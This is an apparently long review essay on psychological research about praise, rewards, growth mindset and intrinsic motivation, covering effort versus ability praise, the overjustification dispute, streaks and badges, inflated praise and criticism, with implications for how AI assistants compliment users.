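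Some comparisons with the control group favored praise. Children who heard that they must have worked hard were more persistent than those who heard nothing more (d = 0.61, p = .022), but correcting for comparisons between every pair of groups raised the p-value to .24. Children who heard that the pieces must have been easy to rotate and fit were more likely than the control group to suggest a strategy for the camel. That result remained significant after correction for testing six separate answers, and it fits the idea that talking about how a task works helps people think about what to try next.

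The experiment could not settle whether person praise is worse than process praise. Bennett-Pierre and colleagues designed it to detect only large effects (d = 0.8), with 30 children in each group. The difference in persistence was 0.22 in favour of process praise, with a confidence interval from about –0.3 to 0.7. The six answers were only loosely related, which makes the combined score noisy. The researchers point out that a single failure may have been too little, and that they never called a child's performance good or bad, whereas most earlier experimenters did.

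Children did show more effort after process praise in a study of physical skills. In *Perseverance in motor tasks*, De Meester, Galle and colleagues (2024) praised 176 children for succeeding at easy movement tasks, then gave them tasks hard enough to make them fail. The researchers recorded how long the children chose to keep practising and how difficult a task they picked, which are better measures of perseverance than asking children what they would like to do. According to Hong's 2026 summary for Teachers College, Columbia University, children given process praise practised longer than those praised for talent and chose harder tasks than those given neutral praise.

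The exact wording makes this result harder to interpret. *Perseverance in Physical Education*, a set of slides about the project by Galle, Haerens and colleagues (2020), gives the neutral sentence as "Well done" and the talent sentence as "Well done, you're very talented". The effort sentence was "Well done, you tried really hard and I appreciate your effort". Only the effort group heard that the adult appreciated something they had done. They may therefore have done some of the extra practice to earn more appreciation, which is not the motive Mueller and Dweck had in mind.

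*The Effect of Fostering a Growth Mindset in Primary School Children* (2025) describes a Dutch classroom experiment in which 161 children aged 10 to 12 were given a score of 80% on practice problems in probability. Half of them also got a note praising their effort and telling them that hard work makes the brain stronger. The note had no reliable effect on how well they solved later problems, whether similar to the practice ones or of a new kind. The children never failed, so the experiment does not test reactions to failure. It does suggest that a line of written effort praise, which an AI assistant would also provide, may do little for learning when the learner is doing well.

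No one appears to have published a meta-analysis of person and process praise between 2024 and 2026. There also seems to be no registered replication, in which a journal reviews the method before the researchers collect data. A registered replication with several hundred children in each group and laboratories in several countries could measure an effect of 0.2, which the existing experiments are too small to do.

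### Three claims that people often run together

The University of Edinburgh announced the 2019 results under the headline *No benefit in growth mindset theory, study says*, and said that pupils would progress faster if schools discarded growth mindset interventions. But Li and Bates had tested praise and, separately, whether children's beliefs about intelligence correlated with their grades. They had not tested any intervention programme. Supporters make the reverse error when they cite a successful school programme as evidence for praising effort.

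Three claims about praise and growth mindset should be kept separate: that different kinds of praise change how people react to failure, that people with a growth mindset achieve more, and that lessons about growth mindset raise students' grades.

A meta-analysis by Sisk and colleagues (2018) combined 129 studies with 365,915 students to test whether mindset predicts achievement. *Do Growth Mindset Interventions Impact Students' Academic Achievement* (Macnamara and Burgoyne, 2022) reports that mindset accounted for only 1% of the differences in achievement, a correlation of about 0.1 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Yeager and Dweck object that the method gave small, unusual samples about as much weight as huge representative ones. They cite correlations with test scores of 0.27 and 0.28 among 300,000 Californian students, and 0.34 among 168,000 in Chile. In the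 2018 round of PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds, the correlation was reliably positive in 72 of 74 countries.

China was one of the two exceptions, and in mainland China the correlation was negative. This may explain why Li and Bates, who worked in China, found no link between mindset and grades. But PISA did not study praise, so its results don't show that the country also explains their weak results for praise.

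Even a correlation of 0.3 leaves more than 90% of the differences in achievement unexplained, and it doesn't show that mindset causes achievement. Students who get good marks may come to believe in improvement because they have improved. Following students over time helps to separate these possibilities. Blackwell, Trzesniewski and Dweck (2007) followed 373 students from the start of a difficult stage of school and found that mathematics grades rose only among those with more of a growth mindset. Li and Bates tried to replicate this in *Testing the association of growth mindset and grades across a challenging transition* (2020) but, according to Macnamara and Burgoyne, found no reliable relationship between mindset and grades, even among students facing a hard transition.

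### Whether growth mindset lessons raise grades

In a typical lesson, students read that the brain grows stronger with use, like a muscle, and then write a letter of advice to a struggling classmate. Much of the early enthusiasm for these lessons came from a second study in the same 2007 paper, with 91 students. Grades didn't rise among students who took the lessons, but they fell in the comparison group, and the researchers concluded that the lessons had prevented a decline.

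Sisk and colleagues also combined the results of mindset programmes and found an average benefit of d = 0.08. Achievement rose reliably in studies where the lessons had failed to change students' mindsets, but not in those where they had succeeded. If that pattern is real, something other than a change in mindset produced the gains.

Yeager, Hanselman and colleagues (2019), in *A national experiment reveals where a growth mindset improves achievement*, ran the largest test in the United States. They gave an online programme lasting less than an hour to a nationally representative sample of about 12,500 ninth graders, with a control group. The programme improved the grades of lower-achieving students, and more students overall chose and stayed in harder mathematics classes. Yeager and Dweck report that independent analysts confirmed the results and that a team in Norway found similar ones.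 They also acknowledge that two programmes delivered by teachers had no discernible effect on achievement.

Macnamara and Burgoyne then combined 63 studies with 97,672 students. The average benefit was d = 0.05, and it was no longer reliable after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. In the 13 studies where the lessons changed students' mindsets, the estimate was 0.04. In the six studies they judged highest in quality, it was 0.02, with a margin of error from –0.06 to 0.10. They also found that researchers who stood to gain financially from positive results reported larger effects.

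In the same period, Burnette and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion. *Growth mindset and socioeconomic inequality in academic achievement* (2025) compares the two analyses and gives Burnette's main estimate of the effect on achievement as 0.14. A new programme's effect could be expected to fall between –0.08 and 0.35. Burnette and colleagues found larger benefits in focal groups, meaning students the original researchers had singled out, such as those at risk of low grades.

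Tipton and colleagues (2023), a group that includes Yeager, defended this approach. They argued that an average hides differences between students, and that at-risk students benefited when Burnette's method was applied to Macnamara and Burgoyne's data. Macnamara and Burgoyne, in *A Spotlight on Bias in the Growth Mindset Intervention Literature* (2023), replied that Tipton and colleagues had changed information about 22 of the 63 studies, often without explanation, and that some of the new figures ignored differences between groups that existed before the lessons began. They added that focal groups varied from study to study, and that the original researchers may have picked some of them after seeing who improved.

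Macnamara and Burgoyne have a stake in this dispute, but their criticism about focal groups is serious. If one team reports gains for poor students and another for students with a fixed mindset, the combined result doesn't show who will benefit next time. Macnamara and Burgoyne also have the advantage of having preregistered their analysis, which Burnette and colleagues did not do. The national experiment is harder to dismiss, because it found gains in a group already expected to benefit under mindset theory. The two sides' estimates for the average student are closer than their language suggests, since 0.05 and 0.14 both fall below the usual threshold for a small effect.

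Studies of whether growth mindset lessons raise grades have very little bearing on the praise claim. The lessons teach students that the brain can change and intelligence can grow, while "You must have worked hard" only comments on one success. The outcomes also differ, since school grades depend on months of teaching, homework and exams, while the praise experiments measured reactions within minutes. Lessons could fail to raise grades even if a child told "you must be smart" gives up sooner on the next puzzle.

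Successful mindset lessons would not show that effort praise works, either. Macnamara and Burgoyne found that in 94% of the programmes, the lessons differed from the control condition in more than their message about mindset, so students may have gained from something else, such as encouragement to study. Even if the message did help, students would have learned it from an explanation rather than from praise.

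### How well each claim stands

The claim about praise has moderate support in children and weak support in adults. Person praise has led to worse reactions than process praise in several American experiments and in De Meester's study, though not reliably in Bennett-Pierre's. Later studies have not replicated the large effect on performance that Mueller and Dweck reported, and the data from Harbin suggest an effect closer to 0.2 standard deviations. An assistant that tells a new writer they are a natural may make the first rejection a little harder to take, but there is no good reason to expect their work to suffer badly.

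Strong evidence shows that a growth mindset correlates with higher achievement in most countries, although researchers dispute the size of the correlation. There is only weak evidence that a growth mindset causes the higher achievement.

Growth mindset lessons probably don't noticeably raise the grades of students in general. The narrower claim that a well-designed lesson gives lower-achieving students a small benefit has moderate support, mostly from the national experiment.

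## When rewards and praise weaken interest in a task

Most experiments on person and process praise measure what happens after a failure. More than two decades earlier, psychologists had begun to study a harm that can occur without any failure. For example, someone who writes stories for pleasure and starts to receive rewards for it may come to write for the rewards, then lose interest when they stop. Researchers first showed this undermining effect with money and prizes. Praise usually doesn't have this effect, but some exceptions resemble things AI products do.

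### Puzzles, headlines and felt-tip pens

Around 1970, most psychologists expected people to do something more often while they were rewarded for it, and to return to their earlier level when the rewards stopped. Edward Deci suspected they might drop below that level. *Beyond Reinforcement*, by Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, describes the three experiments from Deci's doctoral research that he published in 1971.

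In the first experiment, 24 students worked on Soma, a puzzle in which blocks fit together into three-dimensional figures, in three sessions on different days. In the second session, one group earned $1 for each puzzle they solved, while the other group never heard about payment. In the third session, Deci told the paid group that the budget had run out. Deci also introduced the free-choice measure in this experiment. An observer secretly timed each student during an eight-minute break in the first and third sessions. The paid students lost interest between those sessions relative to the unpaid group, but the difference was only marginally significant.

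The second experiment took place at a college newspaper, where one team of four headline writers earned 50 cents per headline for three weeks. After the payments stopped, the unpaid team kept getting faster, while the paid team hardly improved. Deci treated speed as a sign of intrinsic motivation, which is questionable because a bored writer may also hurry. With only two teams, any other difference between them could also explain the result.

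The third experiment repeated the first with praise in place of money. Students who solved a puzzle heard that they had done very well and that "many participants did not complete it". Students who failed heard that the puzzle was very difficult and that they had been making good progress. Over the sessions, interest held steady among students who received praise and fell among those who did not. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that all three experiments were small and that the groups differed in interest from the start, but the results still suggested that money and praise might have different effects.

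In 1973, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett tested the effect of prizes on 51 preschoolers who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They had selected roughly the half of the nursery school's children who showed the most interest in the pens, according to *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* Some children agreed to draw for a "Good Player" certificate with a gold seal and a ribbon. Others received the certificate as a surprise after drawing, and the rest drew and received nothing.

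One to two weeks later, teachers put the pens out in the classroom during free play. Children who had drawn for the certificate spent 8.6% of their time with the pens, compared with 16.7% for those who had received nothing and 18.1% for those who had received the certificate as a surprise. Judges also gave lower ratings to the pictures drawn for the certificate. Since the surprised children got the same certificate and kept their interest, the loss of interest must have come from expecting it.

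### Why a reward might reduce interest

Lepper, Greene and Nisbett explained their result with self-perception theory, which holds that people work out their own motives partly by observing what they do and the circumstances in which they do it. A child who draws for a certificate has an obvious reason to draw, and so gives less weight to enjoyment as a reason. They called this overjustification, because the child has more reasons to draw than necessary.

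This account doesn't easily explain why rewards reduce young children's interest, since young children don't seem to reason about causes in this way. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards*, describe how Lepper and others later revised it. In the revised account, children first learn from particular cases, such as having to finish a chore before going out to play. From many such cases, they gradually learn that a task is probably boring if someone offers a reward for doing it.

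In cognitive evaluation theory, Edward Deci and Richard Ryan argued that intrinsic motivation depends on two needs, to feel competent and to feel that one's actions are one's own. A person can experience any reward as control or as information about their competence. If it feels like control, they come to see the cause of their behaviour as outside themselves and lose interest. Information that they are competent raises their interest, provided they still feel they are acting freely.

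The theory makes different predictions for different rewards. Paying someone just to work on a puzzle puts some pressure on them without showing whether they are good at it, so it should reduce their interest. A prize for doing well creates more pressure but also shows that they are good at the task, so its effect depends on which they notice more. The theory is hard to refute with prizes alone, because either result could fit. Researchers can test it by keeping the feedback about skill equally positive and changing only the pressure, as some have done with praise.

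The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, assume that the person offering a reward often knows something that the recipient doesn't, such as how hard the task is or how able the recipient is. The recipient knows this, and so tries to work out why the person is offering the reward. Suppose half of a teacher's puzzles are dull, and she offers a prize for 80% of the dull ones but only 20% of the fun ones. A child who knows nothing about a puzzle except that it comes with a prize should conclude that it has an 80% chance of being dull.

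In the general model, the giver knows a fact β, such as the recipient's ability, and chooses a policy p, such as the size of a bonus. The recipient sees p, forms an estimate β̂ of the fact, and chooses an amount of effort e. The recipient may also have some private information σ, such as how the task has felt so far. If U is the giver's payoff and e* the effort the recipient finds best, the giver's best policy satisfies

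$$E_\sigma\left[\frac{\partial U}{\partial p}+\frac{\partial U}{\partial e}\frac{\partial e^*}{\partial p}+\frac{\partial U}{\partial e}\frac{\partial e^*}{\partial \hat\beta}\frac{\partial \hat\beta}{\partial p}\;\middle|\;\beta\right]=0.$$

The first term is what a slightly larger bonus costs the giver, and the second is the value of the extra effort it produces. Economists had already studied both at length. The third term, which is new, is the change in effort caused by what the recipient infers from the bonus. If a larger bonus makes people think less of the task or of themselves, this term is negative and the bonus achieves less than it seems to. The inference remains after the bonus ends, so people may be less willing to do similar tasks.

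A reward can weaken interest in a task by signaling bad news about the task or the recipient, but only under two conditions. The giver must know something relevant that the recipient doesn't, which is more likely in education or a new occupation than in a routine job. The giver must also be more inclined to offer the reward when the task is unattractive or the recipient is weak. By contrast, if bosses give more freedom to employees they think highly of, receiving freedom is good news and raises motivation. Bénabou and Tirole apply the same reasoning to praise, help and supervision.

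Bénabou and Tirole simplify their model by assuming that people reason perfectly about each other's motives. On that assumption, a new writer would learn nothing about their ability from a compliment that an assistant gives to everyone. But a writer who takes the compliment at face value might feel encouraged for a while.

Behaviourists have offered explanations that don't use the idea of intrinsic motivation. Robert Eisenberger and Judy Cameron argued in 1996 that people who are rewarded regardless of how well they do learn that they can't control the rewards, and become passive. They argued that rewards for good work would teach people that effort leads to reward, which would make effort itself more attractive. On this view, a harmful reward can usually be fixed by tying it more closely to the quality of the work. According to cognitive evaluation theory, this would often make people feel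 more pressure.

### The dispute over 25 years of experiments

By the early 1990s, many people had concluded from about a hundred experiments that rewards do harm in general. Philip Zimbardo wrote in a 1992 textbook that "A reward a day makes work out of play." But when Cameron and W. David Pierce pooled the experiments in 1994, they found that rewards had no reliable effect overall on free-choice behaviour. They said teachers had no reason to resist incentive systems and proposed that psychologists abandon cognitive evaluation theory. Two years later, Eisenberger and Cameron called the undermining effect largely a myth.

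Deci and colleagues replied in 1999 with a meta-analysis of 128 experiments. Lehtivuori's newer analysis provides figures to compare with those from both sides.

| Reward | Deci and colleagues, free choice | Deci and colleagues, reported interest | Eisenberger and Cameron, free choice | Lehtivuori, free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise and other positive feedback | +0.33 | +0.31 | +0.38 | +0.33 |
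| Unexpected reward | no reliable effect | no reliable effect | no reliable effect | no reliable effect |
| Reward for working on the task | –0.40 | –0.15 | –0.29 | –0.42 |
| Reward for finishing the task | –0.36 | –0.17 | no reliable effect | –0.48 |
| Reward for doing the task well | –0.28 | no reliable effect | no reliable effect | –0.24 |

An effect of –0.40 means that the average rewarded participant later chose to spend less time on the task than about 65% of unrewarded participants did. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001) report in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* that, among children, the effect of tangible rewards was at least as strong a week or more later as it was immediately afterwards.

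The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Both found that positive feedback raises interest, that surprise rewards do no harm, and that people offered a tangible reward just for doing an interesting task spend less time on it afterwards. In *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation*, Cameron and Pierce (1996) described this last result as the only negative effect and thought teachers could easily avoid it by rewarding good work. A later analysis by Cameron's group looked at interesting and dull tasks separately. On interesting tasks, it again found that expected, tangible rewards did harm when they were only loosely tied to performance. On dull tasks, rewards increased the time people chose to spend on the task.

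The main disagreement is over rewards for finishing a task or doing it well, and much of it comes from choices about which data to use. Deci and his colleagues left out dull tasks, where there is little interest to lose, and measurements taken while the reward was still on offer. They objected that Cameron and Pierce had discarded about 20% of the results as outliers, compared with 4% in their own analysis. Both sides kept arguing after 1999. In *The pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, Deci, Ryan and Koestner (2001) wrote that the newest analysis by Cameron's group appeared to repeat the errors of the earlier ones.

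Lehtivuori's figures for free choice support Deci's side on this point, but the support isn't fully independent, because Lehtivuori followed the procedure of the 1999 analysis and included only published articles, which tend to report larger effects. Cameron's side has a better case on reported interest, because rewards for doing well don't seem to reduce it.

The most worrying figure in the 1999 analysis is –0.88, from experiments in which some participants earned less than the full reward and the comparison group received no feedback. Deci and colleagues emphasise that rewards normally work this way outside the laboratory, where not everyone wins. But people who receive a smaller reward also learn that they did badly. In three experiments where the comparison group was also told it had done badly but received no reward, the reward made no reliable difference. Most of the damage may therefore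 come from learning of a poor performance, although three experiments are too few to be sure.

### Why praise usually has the opposite effect

Praise raised intrinsic motivation on average in all of these analyses. Experiments with money and certificates therefore don't justify warning people about compliments. In the 1999 analysis, the benefit was clear only for adults: the effect of positive feedback on free-choice behaviour was 0.43 among college students and 0.11 among children. The result for college students is useful for assessing AI assistants because, without it, most of the relevant evidence would come from studies of children.

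Evidence from ordinary workplaces offers some support too. Lehtivuori combined observational studies and found that employees who reported more positive feedback also reported more intrinsic motivation (a correlation of 0.19). Pay for performance had almost no relationship with intrinsic motivation. These correlations can't show that the feedback caused the motivation, since managers may have more good things to tell keen employees.

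The praise in the experiments may have had good effects because it usually contained information about people's competence and because it was unexpected. Praise from an AI assistant could lack both features. Deci and colleagues suggest that praise may rarely do harm partly because people don't usually expect it, and so don't feel that they are working to get it. If an assistant opens every reply with a compliment, its users will soon expect one. A writer might then start pasting in paragraphs to get the compliment, much as the preschoolers drew for the certificate. This is a reasonable prediction from the theory, but the experiments in these analyses did not test an assistant that gives praise every time.

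### Praise that feels like pressure

The best-supported exception is controlling praise, which Ryan tested with college students in *Control and information in the intrapersonal sphere* (1982). Some students received feedback such as "Excellent, you should keep up the good work", where "should" was meant to pressure them to continue doing well. Others only saw their scores and learned that they had done considerably better than average. The first group showed less intrinsic motivation.

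Thane Pittman and colleagues had found the same in 1980 with a different kind of pressure, making some participants responsible for the success of someone else's project. The experimenter told them that most of the data so far had been unusable, but that they were performing well and their own data would be usable if this continued. Other participants heard, "Compared to most of my subjects, you are doing really well."

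Deci and colleagues combined five studies of this kind. Informational praise raised intrinsic motivation by 0.66 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.28 to 1.03), and controlling praise lowered it by 0.44 (0.07 to 0.82). The two effects differ by more than one standard deviation, but the intervals are wide, and the true effect of controlling praise could be anywhere from negligible to large.

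Cameron and Pierce had already objected that most of this research, including Ryan's experiment, lacked an adequate comparison group that received no feedback. Without one, researchers can show that controlling praise is worse than informational praise, but not that it is worse than no feedback. They also pointed out that a 1995 meta-analysis by Shu-Hua Tang and Vernon Hall had found no significant effect of either kind of praise.

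Pittman's two messages differ in more than pressure. Only the informational one compares the participant with other people, so some of its advantage may come from the pleasure of being above average. Given Henderlong and Lepper's worry about praise that compares people, it would be unwise to copy the informational wording into an AI assistant just because it did well in a short experiment.

Even so, the finding fits a 1983 experiment in which Ryan, Valerie Mims and Richard Koestner reported that a monetary reward for good performance reduced interest more when the experimenter gave it in a controlling manner. There is moderately strong evidence that pressure makes both praise and rewards worse, but weaker evidence that controlling praise is worse than no praise.

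"The second scene now follows from the first" gives the new writer information about the story, while "Great work, you should finish the next chapter tonight" combines a compliment with an order. A message that the assistant is looking forward to the next chapter is harder to classify. Some writers would take it as friendly interest, and others might feel obligated to continue, as Pittman's participants perhaps did. Companion apps have used stronger versions of this pressure to keep people from leaving.

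### Replications and newer tests

Deci's first experiment has not replicated well. Researchers who repeated it with 24 undergraduates found that both the paid and unpaid groups spent less time on the puzzles as the study went on, and that individuals varied greatly. They concluded that their results did not support the overjustification effect. But a study of that size has only about a 15% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.4, which is roughly what the meta-analyses suggest. The replication is a better reason to distrust the original experiment, which was equally small, than to distrust the larger body of work that followed.

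Researchers have had similar trouble with brain imaging. According to *The Emerging Neuroscience of Intrinsic Motivation*, Albrecht and colleagues failed to replicate a brain-imaging study of the undermining effect by Murayama and colleagues. The review objects that participants may never have found the new task, which involved telling pictures apart, interesting, and that nobody measured their free-choice behaviour. Both objections are fair, but defenders of a theory can easily make them after a failed replication. Checking in advance that people enjoy the task would prevent the argument.

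The timing of a reward may also matter. Kaitlin Woolley and Ayelet Fishbach argued in 2018 that an early reward can increase intrinsic motivation, because people come to associate its pleasure with the activity. This would be relevant to AI assistants, whose praise arrives within seconds. *Do Immediate External Rewards Really Enhance Intrinsic Motivation?* describes an experiment in which one group expected an extra reward immediately after a reading task and another expected it later. The researchers then changed the timing without warning. On two questionnaires, the group that had started with the immediate reward reported more intrinsic motivation.

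This supports Woolley and Fishbach, but both groups in the comparison expected rewards. An immediate reward could be better than a delayed one and still worse than none. The preschoolers in the 1973 experiment also received their certificates straight after drawing, and they lost interest anyway. The different measures may explain part of the conflict, since undermining has been much weaker in questionnaires than in free-choice behaviour.

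Losing some interest in a task doesn't always mean doing it worse. In 2014, Christopher Cerasoli and colleagues combined 183 samples from schools, workplaces and sport, covering more than 212,000 people. Intrinsic motivation predicted performance with or without incentives, though less strongly when incentives depended directly on performance. It predicted the quality of work better than incentives did, while incentives better predicted quantity. Most of this evidence is correlational, but it suggests that a reward could be more useful to someone who wants to finish fifty vocabulary drills than to someone who wants to write a good story.

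The main limit on all of this research is the choice of tasks. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* notes that nearly all the experiments on undermining measured persistence at simple activities such as puzzles and drawing. Someone who has wanted to write fiction for ten years has deeper reasons to continue than a student who spends an hour on a Soma puzzle, and a few compliments or badges may do little to change those reasons.

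### Streaks, badges and scores

Besides praising users, many AI tutors and language-learning apps count consecutive days of practice, award badges for finished lessons and rank learners by points. These features have no monetary value, but Deci and colleagues classed symbolic awards such as trophies and "Good Player" certificates as tangible rewards. A badge that users know about in advance is therefore closer to the preschoolers' certificate than to a compliment.

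The features differ in what a user must do to earn them. A daily streak usually rewards people for taking part, regardless of how well they do. Both sides of the dispute found this kind of reward harmful when the task is interesting. A badge for completing a lesson rewards finishing, and the two sides disagree about whether such rewards do harm. A score or league table rewards people for doing well, but most people in a league table learn that they are not near the top. All of these features may help more than they harm when the task is dull practice that hardly anyone would do for pleasure.

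Until 2016, user profiles on GitHub, a website where programmers share and work on code, displayed how many days in a row each person had contributed. GitHub then removed the counter without announcing the change. In *How Gamification Affects Software Developers*, Lukas Moldon, Markus Strohmaier and Johannes Wachs (2021) compared what people did before and after. Long streaks became less common and people worked less at weekends. There were also fewer days on which a developer made exactly one contribution, which suggests that some of those contributions had served mainly to keep a streak alive. Some developers who had publicly set out to contribute for 100 days in a row gave up.

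The study shows that a counter can influence what skilled adults do, even in work that many of them enjoy. It doesn't show that the counter had undermined their interest. That would require evidence that the developers contributed less after the removal than they would have if they had never seen a counter, but GitHub removed it for everyone at once. Taking weekends off may also have been good for them.

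*The Demotivating Effect (and Unintended Message) of Awards* (Carly Robinson, Jana Gallus and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised experiment with 15,329 American school students. Some students learned in advance that they could earn an award for perfect attendance, and others received a surprise award for attendance they had already achieved. The promised award did not improve attendance on average, and attendance fell after the offer ended. The surprise award also reduced later attendance.

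Self-perception and the feeling of control don't easily explain this result, because surprise rewards had seemed harmless in the laboratory. The researchers' follow-up surveys suggest an explanation closer to Bénabou and Tirole's. Students who received the award seemed to infer that they had attended more than their classmates and more than the school expected, and so felt free to miss a few days. A badge for practising five days in a row could likewise suggest that three would have been enough. But school attendance is a duty for most students, so the experiment can't show how an award affects an activity people love.

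An AI company could test its own product more directly by randomly assigning new users to versions with and without a streak counter, removing the counter after a few months, and comparing how much each group practises from then on. Measuring practice while the counter is running would not show whether it weakens interest, because behaviourists and their critics agreed that people do more of something while they are being rewarded for it.

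## Inflated praise, and how much of it AI models give

In most of the experiments on rewards, positive feedback raised people's interest, perhaps because it showed them they were doing well. Users can learn the same from an AI assistant's compliment only if the assistant would have responded differently to worse work. Inflated praise, which is stronger than the performance deserves, weakens the link between compliments and quality. It may also discourage some recipients.

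### What a compliment is worth as evidence

Suppose 30% of the drafts that writers send to a reviewer are good, and the reviewer praises 90% of the good ones. How much a writer can learn from praise then depends on how often the reviewer praises weak drafts too. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a praised draft is good:

$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{praise})=\frac{P(\text{praise}\mid\text{good})\,P(\text{good})}{P(\text{praise}\mid\text{good})\,P(\text{good})+P(\text{praise}\mid\text{weak})\,P(\text{weak})}$$

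Suppose 300 of 1,000 drafts are good. A selective reviewer praises 270 of the good drafts and 140 (20%) of the weak ones, so a praised draft has a 270 in 410 chance of being good, or about 66%. A generous reviewer praises the same 270 good drafts but 595 (85%) of the weak ones, so the chance falls to 270 in 865, or about 31%, which is barely higher than the 30% chance for an unreviewed draft.

The two reviewers are equally likely to praise a good draft. But the selective reviewer is 4.5 times as likely to praise a good draft as a weak one, while the generous reviewer is only 1.06 times as likely. The chance that a draft is good drops to 5% when the selective reviewer doesn't praise it and to 22% when the generous reviewer doesn't, though the generous reviewer withholds praise from fewer than one draft in seven.

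These figures assume that the writer knows the reviewer's habits. A writer who mistakes the generous reviewer for the selective one will believe the draft has a 66% chance of being good when the real chance is 31%, and may send it to magazines too early. Writers who distrust indiscriminate praise avoid this mistake, but they learn nothing useful from the praise.

People seem to take a reviewer's habits into account from an early age. Asaba, Hembacher and colleagues (2018), in *Young children use statistical evidence to infer the informativeness of praise*, showed 86 adults videos of two teachers commenting on a child's six tracings, three good and three bad. One teacher said "Wow, that's great!" about all six, while the other said it only about the good ones and called the rest okay. The adults then heard that each teacher had praised one of two tracings by another child, both hidden in envelopes.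 Asked which tracing the child should enter in a contest, 87% chose the one the selective teacher had praised. When asked which teacher was trying to be nice, 93% named the one who praised everything.

In a second experiment, 40 children aged four and five made two tracings of their own, and 73% trusted the selective teacher's praise over the generous teacher's. A third experiment tested whether children simply preferred a teacher who praised less often. In it, 23 four-year-olds compared the selective teacher with one who praised just as often but only for bad tracings, and 74% trusted the selective teacher.

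These results show whose praise people trust more, but not how heavily they discount the other teacher's praise. The participants had also watched both teachers judge work whose quality was easy to see, whereas someone using an AI assistant usually sees only its replies to their own work. A writer could test the assistant's praise by pasting in a story they know is bad.

### Inflated praise and low self-esteem

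Inflated praise may also affect which tasks people are willing to try. In *That's Not Just Beautiful—That's Incredibly Beautiful!*, Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues (2014) predicted that it would set a standard that children with low self-esteem would fear missing. They counted praise as inflated if it contained a word such as "incredibly" or "perfect", whether or not the child's work deserved it, so they studied very strong praise, some of which may have been accurate.

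Adults seem to give inflated praise most often to the children it might discourage. In the first study, 712 adults wrote what they would say to imaginary children who had made a drawing, solved a maths problem or played the piano. Their praise was inflated 33% of the time for children described as having low self-esteem and 18% of the time for the others. In the second, 114 parents gave their own child 12 maths exercises at home. They praised the child about six times in five minutes, and gave more inflated praise to children with lower self-esteem, even after the researchers adjusted for how many exercises each child had solved.

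The third study tested the effects on 240 children aged 8 to 12 at a Dutch science museum. Each child copied a Van Gogh painting and got a note supposedly from a professional painter, who was made up. The note called the drawing "incredibly beautiful" or "beautiful", or did not evaluate it. The children then chose what to draw next from four pairs of figures, each with an easy one and a hard one. They knew they might make many mistakes on the hard figures but would learn a lot.

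On average, the type of praise made no difference to how many hard figures the children chose, but its effect depended on their self-esteem. Each standard deviation lower in self-esteem went with about 0.25 fewer hard figures, out of four, after inflated praise and about 0.3 more after modest praise. Compared with modest praise, inflated praise reliably reduced the number of hard choices only among children more than 1.3 standard deviations below average in self-esteem, or about one child in ten if the scores followed a bell curve. It increased the number among children more than half a standard deviation above average.

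Modest praise may have helped children with low self-esteem, which would explain part of this gap. Brummelman and colleagues don't rule this out, because they report no direct comparison between inflated praise and no praise for these children. A later experiment makes this explanation more likely. In *Parental praise and children's exploration*, Brummelman, Grapsas and van der Kooij (2022) had 202 children of the same ages copy a line in virtual reality 60 times. The children couldn't see their drawings and learned only whether each attempt had succeeded. Halfway through, a parent said over the headphones "You did well!" or "You did *incredibly* well!", or gave no praise.

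The researchers measured how much the children varied their movements after a failure, as a sign that they were looking for a better method. Children with low self-esteem explored more after modest praise than after inflated praise or none. Inflated praise had no reliable effect compared with no praise. The effects were small, and the task was too short to show whether the extra exploration improved the children's drawing.

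In both experiments, modest praise made children with high self-esteem less adventurous. If that is right, no single strength of praise suits everyone, and an assistant doesn't have enough information about a new user to choose the right one. An assistant might give stronger praise to a user who seems unsure of their work, as adults do with unsure children, but these experiments suggest that moderate praise would be better for that user.

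The evidence from children is moderate at best, because it comes mainly from one group of researchers and both results are effects that vary with self-esteem, not overall effects. There is less evidence about adults. Brummelman and colleagues cite studies in which adults with low self-esteem sometimes reacted badly to extremely positive evaluations because they doubted they could live up to them.

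### When a compliment implies low ability

In an experiment by Wulf-Uwe Meyer, adults took warm praise as a sign of low ability. Psychologists call this the paradoxical effect of praise. It is strongest when the task is easy and everyone knows the result, because the listener then learns nothing new about the performance from the praise and may attribute it to low expectations. Criticism after a failure can have the reverse effect, since it may suggest that the teacher had expected more.

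This inference may matter in classrooms. *You did incredibly well!* (2023) reports that teachers gave more inflated praise, though not more praise overall, to pupils from families of low socioeconomic status than to equally successful pupils from families of high status. The teachers were also more likely to attribute the poorer pupils' success to effort. In a second study, 63 children aged 10 to 13 read about pairs of pupils who both got 7 questions out of 10 right but received different praise from their teacher. The researchers concluded that inflated praise can make pupils from poorer backgrounds seem less smart, though more hardworking.

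Neither "beautiful" nor "incredibly beautiful" led the children at the science museum to think that the painter had a low opinion of their ability, and they found all the notes equally sincere. But they had no other child's note to compare with their own and no obvious way to tell how good their drawing was. In Meyer's experiment and the classroom stories, people could see that two equal performances had received different reactions.

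A user rarely sees how an assistant treats other people, so the paradoxical effect is probably uncommon in ordinary use. It could still arise when an assistant congratulates an accountant on adding two numbers correctly, because the accountant knows how easy the task was.

### Whether honest criticism costs motivation

People often inflate praise because they expect criticism to discourage the other person. *A Meta-Analysis of Negative Feedback on Intrinsic Motivation* (Fong, Patall and colleagues, 2018) combined 78 studies to test whether it does. It measures effects in g, which is close to d but corrects for small samples. The figures below come from the version of the analysis that allows the true effect to vary between studies.

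Criticism lowered intrinsic motivation compared with positive feedback (g = –0.36), but had no reliable effect on average compared with neutral feedback or none (g = –0.06). So a reviewer who calls a weak story weak leaves the writer, on average, less motivated than a compliment would have, but no less motivated than if the reviewer had offered no opinion.

That average covers very different results and does not show that criticism is harmless. In a new setting, the effect of criticism compared with neutral or no feedback could be expected to fall anywhere between –1.32 and 1.20. In the few studies that measured motivation before and after the feedback, it fell after criticism (g = –0.44) and did not change reliably after neutral or no feedback. Criticism also made people feel much less competent than praise did (g = –1.00).

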